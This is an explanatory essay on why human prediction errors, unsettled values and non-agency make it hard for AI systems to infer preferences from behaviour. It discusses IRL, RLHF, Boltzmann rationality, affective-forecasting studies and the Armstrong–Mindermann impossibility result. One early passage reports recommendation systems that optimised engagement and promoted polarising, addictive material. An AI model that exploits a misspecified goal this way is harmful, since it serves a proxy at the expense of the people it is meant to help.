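# Human prediction errors, unstable values and non-agency as obstacles to preference learning

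## What preference learning assumes about people

Preference learning is a family of methods that AI systems use to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings, corrections and requests, and then act on the result. Much of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, depends on it. A person has a preference when she ranks one option above another, whether she states the ranking or shows it in a choice. Most of the methods condense a person's preferences into a reward function (economists say utility function), a numerical score for outcomes that should represent everything she wants from them.

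Preference learning depends on a link between what people want and what they do, but that link is loose. People misjudge where their choices will lead. Some of their values change, and others form only when somebody asks about them. Much of what people do serves no particular goal. How much damage this does depends on the method and on which of these problems is present.

### Why designers do not simply write the goals down

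Designers cannot directly program the behaviour they want for many of the tasks they hope to automate. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a mobile robot navigating through clutter. Nobody can specify by hand what it should do for every pattern of sensor readings, and most programs do nothing interesting on realistic input. Designers therefore specify a goal and use an optimisation algorithm to find the behaviour.

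The difficulty then becomes stating the goal correctly. Designers of recommendation systems wanted to show people good content, specified this as content that people will interact with, and got systems that promote polarising and addictive material. The systems optimised the stated goal effectively. Hadfield-Menell also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete statement of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. The result requires that the statement leaves out something the person cares about, and that whatever it leaves out competes for resources with whatever it includes. Better optimisers make this worse because they exploit more of the difference between the stated goal and the intended one.

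The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), using the example of a self-driving car. A passenger asks to go to the airport, but she no longer wants to go there if the hospital calls to say that her child is in the emergency room, or if a traffic jam makes her miss the last flight. Another person would understand that getting to the airport was never her only goal in life, but no designer could list in advance everything that would cancel the request. Russell adds that people do not fully know their own preferences. For example, there are foods they have not tried.

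Machine learning offers a way around this problem, since it is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, in which a system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A more modest system could copy people, but it could at best match them. Hadfield-Menell finds the same limit in a model of a robot that takes orders from a human, where the robot can improve on her performance only by deviating from her orders. To do better for people than they do for themselves, a system needs to separate what they were trying to achieve from how well they managed it, and most of the difficulty in preference learning comes from that separation.

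### Six proposals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a system receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns more of them.

An assistance game is a model with two players, a human who knows her reward function and a machine that must maximise it without knowing what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function she might have and revises these probabilities as the two interact. According to Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, assistance games differ from IRL because the machine's presence affects what the human does. She may, for instance, try to teach it. In the basic model, a machine that is uncertain about her preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it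 was about to do something she dislikes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict which outputs the raters will prefer, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. RLHF is a standard step in making chat assistants.

An approval-directed system takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. It uses the overseer's judgement of each action, rather than goals of its own, to decide what to do.

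Extrapolated values are what a person would want with more knowledge, better reasoning and time to reflect. A system that served them would sometimes act on an estimate of those values rather than on what the person wants today.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. It is more a safeguard for when the system is wrong about what people want than a way of finding out what they want.

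### The planner and the Boltzmann formula

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants, represented by a reward function, and on her planner, the error-prone process that turns her wants into actions. A chess player who wants to win but overlooks a mate in two has an ordinary reward function and a flawed planner. To infer anything about what she wants from her moves alone, a system needs an assumption about her planner.

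The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. It holds that people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit she always takes the best option. Between two options whose utilities differ by one unit, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. A learner runs the calculation backwards. From a record in which she picks one option 73 times out of 100, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the option is worth one unit more to her. A learner that assumes β = 3 infers a gap of a third of a unit from the same record.

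The formula is now applied to much more than observed actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists versions for direct comparisons between options, reward functions that people state explicitly, entire behaviour policies and language. In RLHF, developers use the comparison version to turn raters' judgments into scores.

The formula's weakness is that it allows only for random error, which averages out over many observations. People also make consistent errors, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite decades of psychology research on them, including framing effects, loss aversion and poor estimates of high and low probabilities. The formula can account for these errors only through U, so a learner that relies on it will mistake a person's regular errors for preferences. Researchers could add known biases to the model by hand, but they might miss important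 ones. They could also have the system learn biases and preferences together, though Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, even for a learner that favours simple explanations.

### Three assumptions

The formula rests on three assumptions about people, and each has its place in it.

U(a) scores an action by what it leads to. When several results are possible, it is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. A learner that takes these probabilities from its own model of the world assumes that people predict the results of their choices about as accurately as the model does. This assumption fails when people make predictive mistakes, which are false expectations about what an option will lead to, including how they will feel about it.

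U also has to be a single function that stays the same from year to year and however the person is asked, and that ranks every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences that fit as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". A person with such preferences has settled values. An unsettled value changes, forms only when the person is asked, or does not rank some options against each other. More data does not obviously help. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows for any amount of it, including data from experiments that place a person in a simulated environment with fake memories of her life so far. A commenter objected that someone with a different past would become a different person with different values. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has a really good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

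Finally, the formula assumes that people pursue goals, however noisily. It treats them as agents, meaning systems whose behaviour can be explained well across many environments by one set of beliefs and one set of goals. The definition refers to many environments because even a thermostat looks like an agent when observed in a single room. Non-agency is the degree to which no such explanation fits a person's behaviour.

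The proposals depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe IRL and RLHF as explicitly assuming that people approximately maximise a sum of rewards over time. Researchers have extended assistance games to humans who choose imperfectly or do not yet know their own preferences, but the extended games still contain a reward function for the two players to find.

### A job in another city

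Suppose that Ruth, a pharmacist in Leeds, asks an AI assistant to help her decide about a job in Bristol. The assistant has a record showing that she has opened the advertisement eleven times and has twice started the application form and closed it. A learner that assumed she chooses what she values most, apart from random errors, might conclude that she is nearly indifferent and leans towards staying, but at least three other explanations fit the same record.

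She may expect to be lonely in Bristol for years when she would in fact have friends there by spring. If so, her prediction is wrong, and the half-finished forms are better evidence of what she expects than of what she wants.

Or she may have no settled view of how to weigh her career against her community. After dinner with old friends, she says nothing matters more than having them close, but when the assistant shows her the two salaries side by side, she says she would be a fool to stay. The move may also change her view, since five years of demanding work in Bristol could leave her caring more about work.

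Or there may be no single goal behind her steps. She opens the advertisement because she sits down at her laptop at ten every evening and the tab is still there. She starts the form on days when her manager has annoyed her and closes it when she gets tired.

To tell these apart, the assistant can first check whether correcting a belief would change the choice. It gives Ruth good information about how newcomers to Bristol fare. If she then applies, for reasons she held all along, a mistaken prediction was holding her back.

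If her choice still wavers, the assistant can next check whether she judges it by the same standard over time and when the question is asked differently. It can raise the matter in March and again in June, once as a question about work and once as a question about friends, or ask what she would advise a colleague in her place. If the weight she gives to career keeps changing while the facts stay the same, her value is unsettled, and more facts about rents or colleagues in Bristol may not settle it.

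A person may also have no standard at all. An unstable value still explains some of her behavior while she holds it. Her view of friendship on Sunday, for example, explains what she does that day. But if no goal explains what she does even on a single evening, and the hour and her mood predict her next step better than any goal does, she is not acting as an agent. A learner can still fit a reward function to those evenings, but the function will describe her routine rather than a goal.

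The test does not always separate predictive mistakes from unsettled values. Suppose that Ruth would stop feeling lonely within a year of moving to Bristol, but only because she would come to care less about having her old friends nearby. Her forecast of loneliness is false, and correcting it might persuade her to move, which suggests a predictive mistake, but the change in what she cares about also suggests an unsettled value. The corrected forecast might even make her like the move less, because she does not want to become someone who no longer misses her friends. It is hard to say what evidence would show whether she is then persisting in an error or acting on a value she holds.

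### Russell on error, change and whether people have preferences

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines are initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is their ultimate source of information about them. Russell then devotes much of a chapter to the ways people make this approach difficult.

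Russell begins with human error. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose. It is more sensible to infer that he wanted to win but could not calculate well enough, so the machine needs some account of how people think. Russell illustrates how far people are from perfect rationality with a calculation. A human life involves about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement, yet a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in existence, running for a year, could list every possible sequence of English words only up to eleven words long. So nobody selects the best available life. People work inside nested commitments, which Russell calls subroutines, and consider only the options that arise there. While he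 types a sentence, it does not occur to him to burn down his house for the insurance money. Likewise, Ruth at ten in the evening is choosing between the form and her bed, and a machine would be wrong to infer that she is choosing between two careers.

A machine that learns preferences from behavior must also account for emotion. If a mother slaps her ten-year-old over undone homework, the machine should usually attribute this to anger and poor self-control, not to a preference for cruelty. But her anger may also show how much she wants the child to do well.

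In all these cases Russell puts the fault in the planner. He expects machines to find "deep underlying preferences" behind it, "to the extent that they exist". That condition matters because, although his subroutines explain why a person with goals looks erratic from moment to moment, they do not show that the person's commitments, taken together, serve one set of goals. On the podcast he conceded that a machine must assume something to get started, and proposed "minimal rationality", the assumption that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. This is plausible for a move that wins a chess game at once, but it helps little with the Leeds and Bristol example.

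Russell says that people do have preferences, in the sense that there are futures they would like and futures, such as near-term extinction, that they would rather avoid. But they can be uncertain about what they prefer. He has never eaten durian, which some people adore and others compare to sewage, and he cannot work out by thinking whether he would like it. He also cannot say which of two Go positions he prefers, because of the computation required. A school leaver choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" faces both kinds of uncertainty, as well as ordinary uncertainty about the world, such as whether the mine will stay open. Russell concludes that choices between options described in so little detail are only indirect evidence of preferences. The preferences themselves rank whole future lives, as if a person could experience each one as a film and then choose. She may not know beforehand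 which film she will prefer, but he holds that there is an answer, "based on who you are now".

This deals well with mistaken predictions, since Ruth's fear of loneliness then counts as a poor guess about a film she has not seen. Unsettled values are harder to deal with, because seeing the films might change her, and she might choose differently if she saw them in the other order.

Russell also discusses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that each person contains two selves with conflicting preferences. In one of Kahneman's experiments, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more. Kahneman explains that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly neglect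 its duration. Russell declines to call the choice irrational on that ground alone, since people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the participants made a mistake about the water or had a preference about how experiences end.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, is more troubled by preferences that change over time. He distinguishes preference update, in which someone learns what her preferences are (by tasting durian, say), from preference change, which is caused by something other than evidence, such as drugs or brain surgery in extreme cases. Preference change makes it unclear whose preferences count. People's wishes about end-of-life care often shift dramatically once they fall seriously ill, and Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. It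 is also hard to see why anyone would rationally agree to a change in her preferences, since it makes her future self less likely to do what she now wants.

Russell argues that forbidding machines to alter preferences will not work, because any useful machine alters people's experiences and experience alters preferences. He suggests instead that machines learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable. His candidates are processes whose effect on their own preferences people cannot predict, such as travel or time alone to think. He calls these processes "preference-neutral" and grants that some will dispute the label. Ruth's move would be a doubtful candidate, since she may have a fair idea of how five years of demanding work would change her preferences.

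Russell is least certain about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards, for example, saving for retirement. If people keep saving after the nudge is removed, either their preferences have changed or the process that turns preferences into behaviour has, and Russell thinks it is quite likely a bit of both. The same uncertainty applies to an assistant that reminds Ruth about her application. If she finishes the form and keeps applying for jobs after the reminders stop, her behaviour will not show whether the assistant fixed how she acts on her preferences or changed the preferences themselves.

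## Predictive mistakes and how they distort inferred preferences

People make three kinds of predictive mistake. Someone may hold a false belief about the world, as when she walks to a café that closed last month. She may fail to plan ahead, because she doesn't look far enough into the future or misjudges what she will do later. Or she may foresee events correctly but be wrong about how they will make her feel. Ruth could make all three mistakes at once if she overestimates the rents in Bristol, tells herself every night that she will finish the form at the weekend, and wrongly expects to be lonely for years.

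These mistakes leave different kinds of evidence. An assistant that knows what Ruth has read can often guess that she is wrong about the rents. Her broken plans show up in the order of her actions over several weeks. Her forecast of loneliness may leave no evidence, because if she stays in Leeds she will never find out that it was wrong.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose that option X is truly worth 10 to a person and option Y is worth 6, but she expects only 4 from X. She is right about Y. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she picks Y with probability

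e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.88

An observer who assumes that her beliefs are correct works backwards from this figure. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), is about 2, so the observer concludes that Y is better for her by 2 units, when in fact X is better by 4.

The observer is out by 6, which is exactly how much she underestimates X. If the gap is the value of X minus the value of Y, and a forecast error is what she expects from an option minus what it is really worth, then

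inferred gap = true gap + (forecast error for X − forecast error for Y)

In the example this gives 4 + (−6 − 0) = −2, so underestimating one option reverses the inferred ranking. If she underestimated both options by the same amount, the errors would cancel and the observer would infer the correct gap.

Random noise has a different effect. Suppose she values both options correctly but chooses carelessly. She picks X 98 per cent of the time with β = 1, 73 per cent with β = 0.25, and still slightly more often than Y with β = 0.01. However careless she is, an observer with enough data will rank the options correctly. With the forecast error, more data only makes the observer surer of the wrong ranking. A 95 per cent confidence interval for Y's supposed advantage runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 after 100 choices, and from about 1.94 to 2.06 after 10,000. Assuming a different β doesn't help either,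 because it changes the size of the inferred gap but not its sign.

An assistant that acted on this inference would give her Y every time, leaving her 4 units worse off each time and with no chance to find out what X is like. The same arithmetic applies when she is a rater comparing two outputs.

A learner can also make this error while predicting behaviour very well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that perfectly predicts when this person will smoke may have learned nothing about what they value.

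### Forecasts of feelings

Psychologists have studied these errors most closely in affective forecasting, where people predict how they will feel. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared the reactions people expected with those they reported. Three of their studies took place outside the laboratory.

In the first study, students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with those of students who had recently been through one. Students without a partner also predicted how happy a new relationship would make them. In the second, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin predicted how they would feel after being granted or refused tenure, which is a permanent academic post. The researchers also asked 67 former assistant professors, 47 who had received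 tenure and 20 who had been refused it, how happy they were. In the third, voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas predicted how happy they would be a month after each possible result, and the researchers telephoned them a month later to ask how happy they were. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Average forecast | Average reported |
|---|---|---|
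| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Preferred candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Preferred candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People overestimated how unhappy the bad events would make them by more than a point in each study. Their forecasts for good events were much closer. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, the average effect (expressed as a correlation) was around 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. If people generally forecast this way, a learner that assumes their choices rest on accurate forecasts will overestimate how much they mind setbacks. For example, if academics turned down risky jobs, it would infer that rejection would cause them a level of distress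 that few of them would actually feel.

The tenure figures are famous, but only seven of the respondents had been refused tenure in the previous five years. The forecasts were roughly right for decisions six to ten years old. Self-selection is also a problem, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. The academics who most dreaded refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who were refused may have been the ones who cared least. The election study avoids this problem because the same people made the forecast and lived through the result, which they could not control. But the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters.

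Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of the error, two of which have received most attention. One is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as a tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and to underestimate how far other events will affect one's thoughts and feelings. For example, football fans imagining a win forget their deadlines at work. The other is immune neglect, which gives the 1998 paper its title. People are good at explaining away bad news and finding advantages in it, but they don't foresee that they will do so. In one laboratory study, participants learned that either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians had put them in the worst of three personality types. A program's verdict is easier to dismiss. Across their laboratory studies, Gilbert and colleagues found that forecasters expected to feel equally bad for equally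 long whether or not the news was easy to explain away.

In the election study, people's opinions changed, and they also mispredicted their feelings. Before the vote, supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, rated George Bush at 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and predicted that they would rate him the same a month after he won. They actually rated him at 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. They were wrong about how they would feel partly because they were wrong about what they would think of him. A learner therefore cannot simply add the happiness they failed to predict to their present preferences. The same problem arises with Ruth, who might stop feeling lonely only by coming to care less about her old friends.

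### How much of the error comes from the question

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that part of this bias comes from how researchers asked their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later they report how happy they are in general, with no mention of the event. Both questions use the same words, but someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the first one is about the loss.

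Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who favoured one side in the 2008 American presidential election. The students made similar forecasts whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result, but the question asked after the election affected how closely their reports matched those forecasts. Those who reported their happiness in general had made the usual overestimate, and their forecasts correlated with their reports at only 0.30. Among those who reported their feelings about Barack Obama's victory, the correlation was 0.89. John McCain's supporters were as unhappy about it as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. In a separate group of students who had answered the general question, at least three quarters said they had understood it as a question about the election.

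An experiment on exam grades gives some idea of how much of the bias comes from misunderstanding the question. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered the standard question misjudged their general happiness by an average of 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. Other students had first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made the meaning of the general question clear. Their average error was 0.63 points, so clarifying the question removed about two thirds of the bias.

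Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 1998. They argued that someone who forgets that she won't be thinking about an event later makes a real error about her future, not one created by the researcher's wording. They also designed their laboratory studies to measure feelings a few minutes after the bad news, when nobody could have forgotten it. Wilson and Gilbert replied to the new evidence in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), which mainly criticized Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of 84 earlier studies. They argued that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, merged conditions meant to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. These criticisms don't challenge the finding that most students misread the standard question.

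The dispute affects how far a preference learner should correct people's forecasts. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much a single event will change their general mood. But people also care about how they will feel when they think about the event, and Levine and colleagues found those forecasts fairly accurate. A learner designed to correct for the full gaps reported in 1998 would therefore discount people's fears too heavily. It might push Ruth towards Bristol because she will feel fine most days, even though she had correctly predicted how much it would hurt to miss her friends whenever she thought of them.

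### Tastes, moods and what a choice is for

A person's present state can also distort her forecasts. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin modelled this in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). People understand that their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. If u(c, s) is the utility of consuming c in state s, then a person who is now in state s predicts that in a future state s′ she will get

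(1 − α) · u(c, s′) + α · u(c, s)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes that she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a second helping is worth 8 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. If she shops hungry for a meal that she will eat when nearly full, and α is 0.5, she buys as though it will be worth 5.

Projection bias leaves evidence that a learner can use, because the error depends on a person's state when she chooses. If she orders Thursday's lunch on Monday, once before breakfast and once after, her hunger on Thursday will be the same in both cases. A difference between the orders therefore suggests a mistake, and the size of the difference helps to estimate α. The learner still has to assume that the person's hunger on Monday should not count. That assumption is easy to accept for lunch but harder to accept for Ruth,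 who wants to stay in Leeds after dinner with her friends, because the evening may have reminded her of something she really values.

Daniel Kahneman distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when she lives through it. In the example of X and Y, if the worth of each option to her consists only of how it feels, X has a decision utility of 4 and an experienced utility of 10. Choices reveal decision utility, so learning about experienced utility requires other evidence, such as what people say about their lives as they live them. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* recommends using such reports to set charitable priorities because people misjudge which conditions are hardest to get used to. It names mental illness and chronic pain as the problems donors are most likely to undervalue.

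But a gap between the two utilities shows a mistake only if the person made her choice for how it would make her feel. An academic may want tenure because it lets her work on an unfashionable problem for twenty years. If she is refused and is cheerful again by the following spring, her recovery doesn't show that she was wrong to want it. The happiness scales in the 1998 studies measure one thing that people care about, and a system that treated happiness as a person's whole reward function would be making an assumption that people's choices and moods can't confirm.

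### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

If a person's mistakes are systematic, a learner could try to include them in its model of that person. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and poor planning in a small grid world of streets and restaurants.

Their simulated people choose by a Boltzmann rule but discount the future hyperbolically, so an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. This can make them abandon a plan partway through. For example, suppose k = 1, a donut has a full value of 6, and a vegetarian meal two steps beyond the donut shop has a full value of 10. Three steps before the shop, the donut's discounted value is 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal's is 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so the person sets off for the meal. At the shop door, the donut's value is 6 and the meal's is only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in and eats the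 donut.

A naive planner does not predict that she will give in, because she assumes that at the shop door she will still weigh her options as she does now. A sophisticated planner does predict it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both routes look odd to a learner that allows only for random noise. The naive planner passes up a nearer branch of the same donut chain and then eats donuts anyway, and the sophisticated planner takes a detour for no visible reason.

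Evans and colleagues built a learner that assigns probabilities to many possible people. Each has her own beliefs about which restaurants are open, her own utilities, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a discount strength and a noise level. The learner calculates how probable the observed walk would be for each person, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

From the naive walk, the learner infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. The sophisticated walk is more ambiguous. If a noodle shop further along the route is closed and the person may not know it, she may have taken the detour either to avoid the donuts or to get noodles. In a third test, the same person chose donuts twice and the café once. The learner assigned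 a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues checked these results against human judgment. When 120 people rated possible explanations of the two walks, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the learner's 59 per cent, and also to an even split. Joint inference usefully stopped the learner from being confidently wrong, but it didn't establish what the person wanted. Agreement with human observers shows only that the learner makes the same inferences as people, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than that.

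### When the model of the person is wrong

The learner did as well as it did because its designers had included naive planners, sophisticated planners and false beliefs among the explanations it could consider. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when the true explanation is missing. They describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person.

A system that learns a person's preferences from her behavior can misread her actions. If it thinks she could have done something that was in fact impossible for her, it may infer that she strongly preferred not to do it. It may also treat something as a choice when it was not. When a pilot hits back by reflex at someone who attacks him in the cockpit, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence of his values, but software that labels actions in video classifies it one way or the other without anyone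 noticing.

A learner can infer the wrong preferences when it is mistaken about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it is closed, a learner that assumes she knew infers that she likes walking. Similarly, a learner that has no model of forgetting infers that a person who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it.

A preference learner can also misinterpret a person's plans. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would start at once or never. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it, the learner attributed all her behavior to noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never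 became confident that she didn't care.

Checking predictions doesn't reliably expose such errors. Suppose a woman does a boring task for 99 days in order to achieve something important on day 100. A model based on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100 per cent, but a small error about how the task serves that goal could drop it below 99. Anyone choosing the more accurate model would then keep the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that real-life details would reveal her goal, because someone working towards a goal does a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. But they point to language modelling, where systems that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than systems built around it.

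*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) supports this worry. It drops the assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Its method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances into the future, then learns which of them best matches the person in each situation. The method was tested on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', while a standard IRL method predicted 55 per cent and 63 per cent.

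But the reward functions hardly changed. The rewards learned by the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, close to the correlation between separate runs of the same method. Limited foresight may not distort inferred rewards much in tasks that last a few seconds, or both methods may make the same error. We can't tell which from better predictions, because a reward function and a planner can't be separated using behaviour alone. In fact, the most accurate predictor overall was a program that imitated people's actions without learning any reward function.

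### Mistakes that fade with experience

In the example of X and Y, the person still picks X about one time in eight. Unless something stops her from learning, she should notice that X is better than she expected, and her choices should improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different film genres.

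The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose first that the observer knows only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is the gap between what she gets and what the best option would have given her. The observer can then identify her best option by assuming it is whatever she chose last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the alternatives. For example, once a viewer has settled on thrillers, the observer may not be able to tell from her choices whether she finds documentaries tolerable or unbearable.

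In the second, more favourable case, she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula, and her estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones. She still tries every option occasionally, and how often she picks each one reflects its value. An observer who knows β and the sum of all the rewards can recover the full reward function by matching these frequencies over the whole record, because her early mistakes become a smaller and smaller part of the data.

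Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a learner can tolerate predictive mistakes as long as people correct them. In both cases the person sees the true reward of each choice after making it and has many chances to choose again. Film viewers roughly meet these conditions, but Ruth can move to Bristol only once or twice in her life, and an academic usually comes up for tenure once. Even repeated experience may teach people less than it should. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people remember past feelings so poorly that a wrong theory about an ordinary event can last indefinitely.

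## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

The learner that Evans and colleagues built relied on a list of possible mistakes, and nobody has a complete list for real people. A learner cannot infer the list by searching for the combination of preferences and errors that best explains what people do, no matter how much data or computing power it has.

### The easy goal inference problem

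In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets aside every practical obstacle to inferring a person's goals. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem. He thinks it remains wide open and is very tough even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

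Ruth's table would have an entry for every evening she could live through. It would include how she would react if the Bristol salary doubled and what she would say if a friend asked what she really wanted. A learner could learn from the table that she closes the form at twenty to eleven on a Tuesday because she is tired. But no entry would mark this as a mistake or as a decision she stands by, since the table lists only what she would do.

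Predictive accuracy, the standard for comparing models in most of machine learning, is no use for improving on Ruth's decisions. A system that made her decisions with a perfect model of her would close the form at twenty to eleven too. As Christiano puts it, perfect accuracy gets as far as "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than she does, the system has to depart from the table, and only a model of her errors can determine which parts of her behaviour it should keep and which it should discard. Accuracy can't be used to choose that model either, because two accounts of her errors can predict exactly the same actions but classify different ones as errors.

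Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour in full. He also thinks that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what preference learning aims to find.

### Every reward function fits

Christiano describes an unsolved problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that it can't be solved from behaviour alone.

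A policy, π, gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy, so that p(R) = π. The learner knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R. Any pair that produces π is compatible with the evidence.

Every reward function belongs to at least one compatible pair. To prove this, take the planner p that produces π whatever reward function R it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. The person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, though it does rule out some pairs. For example, she can't be perfectly rational and also have a reward function that favours something she always refuses.

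The smallest case is a person who picks a when she could have had b.

| Planner | Value of a | Value of b | What a helper should give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option she values more | 1 | 0 | a |
| Anti-rational: picks the option she values less | 0 | 1 | b |
| Indifferent: picks a whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three explanations predict her choice with certainty, and would still do so after a thousand repetitions. Adding options doesn't help, because if she picks a over b and b over c, the anti-rational explanation reverses the whole ranking. The regretful smoker described by Evans and colleagues comes close to fitting that explanation where cigarettes are concerned. Few people would accept it as an account of someone's whole life, but the reason for rejecting it there does not come from the person's choices.

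Researchers already knew that IRL leaves the reward function ambiguous in other, milder ways. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change what the person prefers. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward function remains even if the learner watches the person in every environment, because the planner can be faulty in all of them.

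### What a wrong guess can cost

Even if a machine gives up on learning the reward function, it cannot find a policy that is reasonably safe whatever that function is. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by adapting a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for machines with corrupted reward signals.

They measure failure by regret, the gap between the value of the best available policy and the value of the policy the machine follows. The proof uses the fact that the best policy for −R is the worst policy for R. If V(R) is the most that any policy can earn under R, then the least that any policy can earn under R is −V(−R), and the distance between best and worst is

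V(R) + V(−R)

Let M be the reward function with the largest distance between its best and worst policies, and let D be that distance. No policy can have a regret greater than D. A policy that earns less than the midpoint between best and worst under M has a regret of more than D/2 under M. A policy that earns more than the midpoint falls in the lower half under −M, so its regret there is more than D/2. A policy at the midpoint has a regret of exactly D/2 under both. Since the person's behaviour rules out neither M nor −M, the machine can't guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

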